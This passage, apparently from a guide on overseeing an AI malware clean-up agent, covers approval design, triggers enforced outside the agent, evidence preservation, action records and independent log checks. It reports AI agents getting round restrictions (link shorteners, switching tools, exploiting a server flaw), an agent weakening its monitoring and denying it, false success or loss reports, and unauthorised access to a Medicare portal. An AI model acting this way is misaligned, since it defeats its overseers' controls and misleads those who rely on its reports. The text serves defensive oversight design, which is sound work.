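The simplest improvement is for the agent to ask less often. In the corroboration example, 231 machines matched both the shared host's address and the wildcard path. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one responder more than 38 hours. If the agent checks signatures first, about 24 machines remain, and it can isolate the ordinary laptops among them without asking.

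The agent can also combine requests. If 15 machines have the same malicious file in the same folder, and the agent proposes the same deletion on each, the responder has only one decision to make. But a batch can hide an exception, so every machine in it should share the same evidence, proposed action and likely consequences. If the finance department uses the package containing the file on one machine to produce invoices, the agent should take that machine out and ask about it separately.

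Better evidence also helps, but a longer explanation may not. Research on automation bias in other fields suggests that explanations often make people more comfortable with a system without making their decisions more accurate. Getting people to check something for themselves seems to work better. So the request could include the agent's reasons for thinking the machine might be healthy, and keep the approve button inactive until the responder has looked up one fact in the log system. For Grigorev, the most useful fact would have been the list of what the command was about to destroy, which included the live database.

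For the most dangerous actions, the company can require a second reviewer. Suppose two responders are each right 83% of the time, their errors are independent, and both must approve a deletion. They would wrongly approve deletion on 2.9% of healthy servers instead of 17%. The expected cost of asking about the login server would fall from about $74,800 to about $33,000, which makes asking worthwhile again. But because either responder can block a deletion, they would wrongly reject 31% of necessary deletions instead of 17%, leaving more removals incomplete. After a rejection, the agent should therefore keep the server contained until somebody has explained the match.

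Two people who read the same summary from the same agent won't make independent errors. Their review works better if they know different things. One could be a responder who understands the attack, and the other could be the person who runs the server and knows what depends on it. The six agencies suggest that several agents can approve moderate-stakes actions, but that high-stakes actions need a human's approval as well as the agents' agreement.

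The company should also measure how well its reviewers catch wrong requests. It can occasionally plant a request it knows is wrong, such as deleting a signed system file, with a safeguard that stops the command from running. Each approval of a planted request shows that the reviewer wasn't checking. The samples will be small, though, so a reviewer who rejects 30 out of 30 planted requests could still be approving nearly 10% of wrong ones.

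### Why the triggers belong outside the agent

A trigger is useless if the agent can find a reason to ignore it. The company could write all seven triggers into the agent's instructions, and a good model would probably follow them most of the time. But a trigger matters when it keeps the agent from finishing its task, which is also when the agent may look for a reason to ignore it.

In October 2026 Anthropic described how its Claude models behaved at such moments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers unintended actions on real websites and servers. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases fall into four groups:

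- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It reached data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of sessions affected. "Most" therefore refers only to the cases Anthropic found and doesn't mean that Claude usually works around restrictions. A search for unintended actions will also find more workarounds than cases where Claude simply stopped.

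Even so, the behaviour is worrying in clean-up, where a restriction may be the only thing protecting a critical file. Sophos recorded something similar when OpenAI's Codex was blocked from downloading Python and switched to another tool. If a clean-up agent treated the protected list as a technical obstacle, it might respond to a refused deletion by looking for a script that could remove the file.

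Software outside the model can stop an agent from getting around a refusal by rephrasing the command. When the central manager refuses a command on a protected target, it can suspend the agent's permission to change that machine and alert a responder. Rephrased commands then fail too, whatever reasons the agent gives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control of this kind that the company built for its own tests. A classifier looks for attempts to probe aggressively or escape from a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

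Anthropic reported that new tooling blocked every example it described from the October cases. It still switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that the tooling caught such behaviour reliably. That caution makes sense, because blocking known examples is easier than catching a new workaround. A company could likewise withdraw its clean-up agent's permission to delete until it understood why the agent had tried to get round a limit.

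Ordinary code can enforce most of the triggers. It can look up whether an action is reversible, whether a machine is on the critical list, how many machines match and whether the last group restarted. It can also calculate *p* from the indicator's measured precision, which matters because an agent that supplied its own probability could cross any threshold by being overconfident. Recognising conflicting evidence or a planted instruction takes more judgement, so the company may need a second model for those. The six agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. The company can still let the agent stop more often than the rules require, but not less often.

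## What the agent must report back, and how to check it

An agent may change hundreds of machines overnight, and the responder who takes over when it stops won't have watched most of that work. The responder needs the agent's report to work out how far the attacker got, finish the clean-up, reverse any mistakes and tell regulators what happened.

The agent's report has several uses, and each needs different facts. The times at which the malicious file arrived on each machine show how the attacker spread, and the earliest one often points to how they got in. To finish the clean-up, the responder needs a list of the machines the agent couldn't reach, and to reverse a mistake, they need an exact description of what was there before the agent acted. A regulator will usually want to know what data the attacker could have read and when the company found out.

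Poireault (2026), in *US*, described American operators of critical infrastructure preparing for new federal rules on reporting cyber incidents while key details of the rules were still uncertain. A company with a legal deadline can't wait until it has reconstructed the whole intrusion, so the agent's first report has to be usable while parts of the intrusion are still unknown.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that if nobody can observe why an AI system made its decisions, the organisation using it may fail to grasp how far an incident reaches and suspend far more than it needs to. A poor report from a clean-up agent can therefore lead to over-removal by people. For example, if responders can't tell which machines the agent changed, they may have to take every machine offline.

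### Saving evidence before removal

Deleting a malicious file removes the attacker's program and the best evidence of what it did. If the program stole passwords, responders may need to take it apart to find out which ones. Deleting a scheduled task can destroy any record of which account created it and when. Killing a process erases whatever it held only in memory, such as the key it used to encrypt stolen files or the address of a second server.

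Investigators therefore start with the evidence that disappears soonest. On a compromised machine, the agent should normally:

1. Copy the memory.
2. List the running processes and open network connections, with the program behind each connection. The memory copy contains most of this in raw form, but a list is much quicker to search, and the memory copy sometimes fails.
3. Copy the disk or, if that would take too long, the logs, the system settings and the attacker's files.
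4. Compute the hash of each item it is about to remove, and store a copy elsewhere. The hash can later show that nobody has altered the copy, and responders can search for it on other machines.

The agent should preserve the evidence before it removes anything. The FBI did a small version of this in 2021, when it saved a copy of each web shell before deleting it.

The order can change with the circumstances. Copying 32 gigabytes of memory may take several minutes, while listing the connections takes seconds, so the list should come first if the attacker seems about to disconnect. Some malware deletes itself when it loses contact with its server, which is a reason to record the connections before isolating the machine. The agent should log every command it runs, because each one leaves traces that someone could later mistake for the attacker's.

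CISA includes memory captures, disk images and files in the evidence that teams should practise collecting, but leaves the order of collection to them. More specific guidance for AI may take a while. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST lists evidence collection and an update of its general incident response guidelines among the areas for future work.

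Saving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. If malware is encrypting the company's files, the agent shouldn't let it run for another five minutes while copying memory. The agent can often stop the encryption and keep the memory intact by suspending the process instead of killing it.

Storage becomes a problem at scale. If the 20 compromised machines in the invented company had 16 gigabytes of memory each, copies of their memory would take up 320 gigabytes, which is easy to store. If 2,000 machines were compromised, the memory copies alone would take up 32 terabytes, and collecting them would delay the removal. The agent could then make full copies of only a few machines, such as the first one the attacker reached and any server that holds customer data. It could take less from the rest: the list of processes and connections, the logs, and a copy of each file it removes.

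### What an action record contains

An action record is the log entry for one action. It should show a responder who knows nothing about the case what the agent did, why, whether the action worked and how to reverse it.

Suppose the bundled library's hash had slipped past the company's checks. Nobody compared the list with the known-good files, and somebody set the limit on matches to 60,000 instead of 60. The agent quarantined the library on five machines, which still worked the next morning, and then on another group of 144. A document viewer stopped opening on some of them, so the agent restored the library and called a responder. This is the record for the group of 144:

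| Field | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number, time, and the person or rule that authorised the action | Action 52, Tuesday 10:02–10:06 UTC; automatic, because quarantine is reversible |
| Evidence | The indicator, its source, the number of matches, and any evidence against it | Library's hash, from the security firm's list; 40,000 matches, limit 60,000; valid signature |
| Target | Each machine's permanent identifier, and the file's full path and hash | 144 machines, list attached |
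| Prior state | Everything needed to put the file back | Location and permissions of each copy; programs that had it open |
| Command | The exact command, including the version of its template | "Quarantine file", version 7, with the attached targets |
| Result | What each machine returned | 141 confirmed, 3 sent no reply |
| Check | A separate observation made afterwards | 10:20: document viewer fails to open on 31 of the 141 |
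| Follow-up | Later actions that change or reverse this one | 53: cancel 3 waiting commands; 54: restore the file; 55: call a responder |

The evidence field shows the cause of the mistake, since a limit of 60,000 makes no sense in a company with 50,000 machines. The record also helps explain why the problem didn't show up on the first five machines. If the quarantine breaks the viewer on 22% of machines, the chance that the viewer still works on all five of a random sample is 0.78^5, or about 29%.

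Action 53 is easy to forget. If three laptops were switched off and the central manager still has commands queued for them, the laptops will quarantine the library when they next connect, perhaps a week after everyone thinks the problem is solved.

Software other than the agent should write most of this record. The central manager can record which command it sent and what came back, and a separate program can run the check. The agent can explain its decision in the evidence field, but a responder still has to judge whether that explanation is right. The record should also link to the log entries and files that the agent read before it acted, because a responder who suspects a prompt injection will need to look for it there.

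### A summary for the responder

A responder can't read hundreds of records in the middle of an incident, so the agent also has to write a short summary. For the library, it could look like this:

> The agent stopped quarantining a shared library and has restored it on most machines. Please decide whether to withdraw the library's hash from the list.
>
> - Observed: After 146 machines quarantined the library, a document viewer failed to open on 31 of them.
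> - Inferred: The viewer depends on the library, which is probably legitimate. It has a valid signature, and 40,000 machines have a copy.
> - Done: The agent sent the quarantine command to 149 machines. It cancelled the command for the 3 that never replied and sent a restore command to the other 146.
> - Verified: 142 machines have the original file again, confirmed by its hash. The viewer opens on 141 of them.
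> - Left undone: The viewer still fails on 1 machine. The 15 machines with the malicious file are isolated, but nobody has cleaned them.
> - Not reached: The agent is missing replies from 7 machines. Of these, 3 may have quarantined the library, and 4 haven't confirmed that they restored it.

The numbers account for every machine, since 141 working, one still failing and seven unknown add up to 149. The summary starts with the decision the responder has to make. It separates the inference from the observations, so the responder can reject the agent's explanation without doubting its counts. The explanation is fairly convincing, because the viewer opened again on nearly all the machines that got the library back.

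The line about the 15 isolated machines matters because the mistake with the library could easily take up everyone's attention. The attacker still has a way back in until somebody cleans those machines and finds the five that the malicious file's hash missed.

### How a report can mislead

Many false reports of success begin with a command that raised no error. On Linux, `rm -f` gives no error when the file doesn't exist, so an agent that mistypes the path gets the same response as one that deletes the malware. A central manager may accept a command but only queue it. Even after a successful deletion, a process that the agent missed may write the file back a minute later. The agent should therefore report a file as removed only after a separate search fails to find it, ideally after a restart.

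Summaries also omit failures. "Restored the library on 142 machines" is true, but it leaves out the seven machines that are unaccounted for. The risk grows when one agent summarises another's summary before a person sees it. An ordinary program should count the outcomes from the action records, and the agent should copy those numbers into its summary. If the outcomes don't add up to the number of targets, the program should reject the summary.

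A result of "no matches" can mislead in a similar way, as it did in Tsegai and colleagues' tests. The report should therefore list separately the machines where a search found nothing, those where the search failed or the records didn't go back far enough, and those the agent never searched.

Agents also make false statements. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that the deleted data was lost for good, which would have done more harm than the deletion if he had believed it. In October 2026, OpenAI described a case in which an agent weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News.

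In the public accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, coding agents often ignored their own mistakes. But the collection can't show how often agents falsely claim to have finished, because it contains only sessions that went badly, and people are probably more likely to post about an accident if the agent ignored it. SecRespond can't show this either, because its agents only wrote plans.

Even a low rate of false "removed" entries would matter in a clean-up, because one missed machine can be enough to let the attacker back in. Suppose an agent logs one "removed" entry per machine, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false. After a clean-up of 20 machines, the chance that at least one still has the malware is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. After a clean-up of 2,000, about 20 machines would still have it.

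### Checking the report independently

A responder can check the agent's claims against logs that the agent didn't write. The central manager should log every command it sends, and the endpoint program should log every change it makes. CISA advises organisations to collect logs on a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. But in some systems, the agent sends its commands through that platform, so the company needs a second copy of the logs somewhere the agent has no account.

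One way to reveal tampering is to chain the entries together. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing entry 52 changes its hash, and therefore every later hash. An intruder who controls the log could recompute all of these hashes or delete entries from the end, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

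Responders can use such logs to catch an agent that claims to have run a command it never sent, or that leaves a command it did send out of its report. The logs don't show whether a command had the right effect. They also don't record anything the agent did outside the logged tools, for example with an access token it found on a machine.

Logs are also useless if nobody can read them in time. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to build their logging strategy around whether they can use the logs during an attack. A company could test this by giving one machine's logs to a responder who had no part in the clean-up and asking what the agent did on that machine between ten and eleven o'clock.

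A fresh scan shows whether the malware is still there or has come back. It should use a different tool from the agent's, and preferably different indicators, so that it can find what the agent missed. Malware can also hide from programs running on the same machine, so on important servers it is better to scan a copy of the disk from another computer. Even then, a clean result is only weak evidence that the attacker has no other way back in, since the ordinary scanner in SecRespond almost never found these other routes. A scan also can't detect over-removal, because it checks for malware, not for missing files such as libraries.

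Service health checks, by contrast, test for damage done by the clean-up. A program can log in, open the document viewer, send a test invoice and compare the results with those from before the clean-up. This catches deletions that broke something, but only if the tests cover it. A healthy server may still be compromised, because an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has good reason to keep the company's services running.

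People can notice things that no program was looking for, such as an administrator account with an odd name. But they can inspect only a few machines, and a small sample easily misses a rare failure. Suppose two of the 20 cleaned machines are still compromised and a responder inspects five at random. The chance of picking at least one of the two is:

1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 45%

With only 20 machines to check, responders should inspect them all. If the agent had cleaned 2,000, a random sample of 149 with no failures would suggest that fewer than 2% were still compromised, but that could still be nearly 40 machines. Inspectors should start from the machine and the original logs, because if they start from the agent's summary, they will tend to look for what it describes.

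A second AI model should not do all of this checking. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, federal guidance from October 2026 on incidents during AI training and testing, advises against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their tests because there was too much data for people to read. A clean-up also produces a lot of data, and a second model can help choose which records a person should read. An ordinary program is more reliable for counting machines and comparing hashes.

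### When the agent caused the harm

Sometimes the report has to describe harm the agent itself caused. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and so breaks the limits its operator set on the task or undermines human oversight. The definition applies even if nobody outside the organisation is affected. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

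Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example from Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through it across May and August. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this.

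The definition separates several cases that would look alike to an employee whose program has stopped working:

- The agent quarantines the library because of a bad indicator and a mistyped limit. It stayed within its rules, so this is an ordinary error.
- The central manager refuses to delete a protected file, and the agent deletes it with a script. This is a control incident if the deletion is significant.
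- The manager blocks the script as well. This is probably a near-miss.
- An attacker's log entry orders the agent to delete the file. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so the injection doesn't count as the main cause of a control incident.

A planted false explanation, like those in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, is harder to classify because the attacker gave the agent a reason to delete something but didn't direct it to. NSA (2026) also describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, which might include the mistake with the library. A company would do better to investigate all five cases the same way and label them afterwards. To do that, it needs to know what the agent had read before it acted, so the action record should include this.

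Hoefer explains that, after an incident, the practices call for organisations to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They also call for organisations to strengthen controls before the system resumes work, and to notify affected parties and the government. Hoefer points out that a candid report helps others prevent the next incident, but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. That gives companies a reason to write less. Automatic action records reduce this problem a little, because the tools create them before anybody knows whether they will be embarrassing.

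CyberScoop reports that the agencies also want executives who know the risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Pausing a clean-up agent is also risky, because the original attacker may still be inside the company's systems. During a pause, the company should suspend the agent's permission to delete, keep whatever it has isolated in isolation, and have people continue the removal.

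### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. The agent wasn't cleaning up after an intrusion, but the case shows that those affected by an agent's actions can wait months to hear about them.

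Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on news reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the fullest timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| July | A separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face leads OpenAI to review earlier activity |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the access during that review |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible |
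| 11 September | Somebody at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

The email arrived 84 days after the access began. For about two thirds of that time, OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done. It then investigated for nearly four weeks before reporting, because it wanted to give a detailed account. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

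The five-paragraph notice explained that the model had used the public reporting interface to run its own commands on the server, without an account or password, and it named an affected page. That was enough for the agency to start investigating. But OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and another 12 days passed before the agency asked for more. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that showed delays within the government too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

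In a smaller incident, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew that anything had happened, so a reporting deadline counted from discovery would have left most of the delay unchanged.

A company whose clean-up agent damages a supplier's or customer's systems can shorten both the time it takes to notice the damage and the time it takes to report it. Somebody is more likely to notice if something other than the agent checks the logs every day. The company can then send a first notice within hours, stating which system the agent touched, what it did there, what is still unknown and when the next update will come. It should send this to a named security contact and phone if nobody confirms having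 read it. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents, which matters because the supplier may notice the missing files first.
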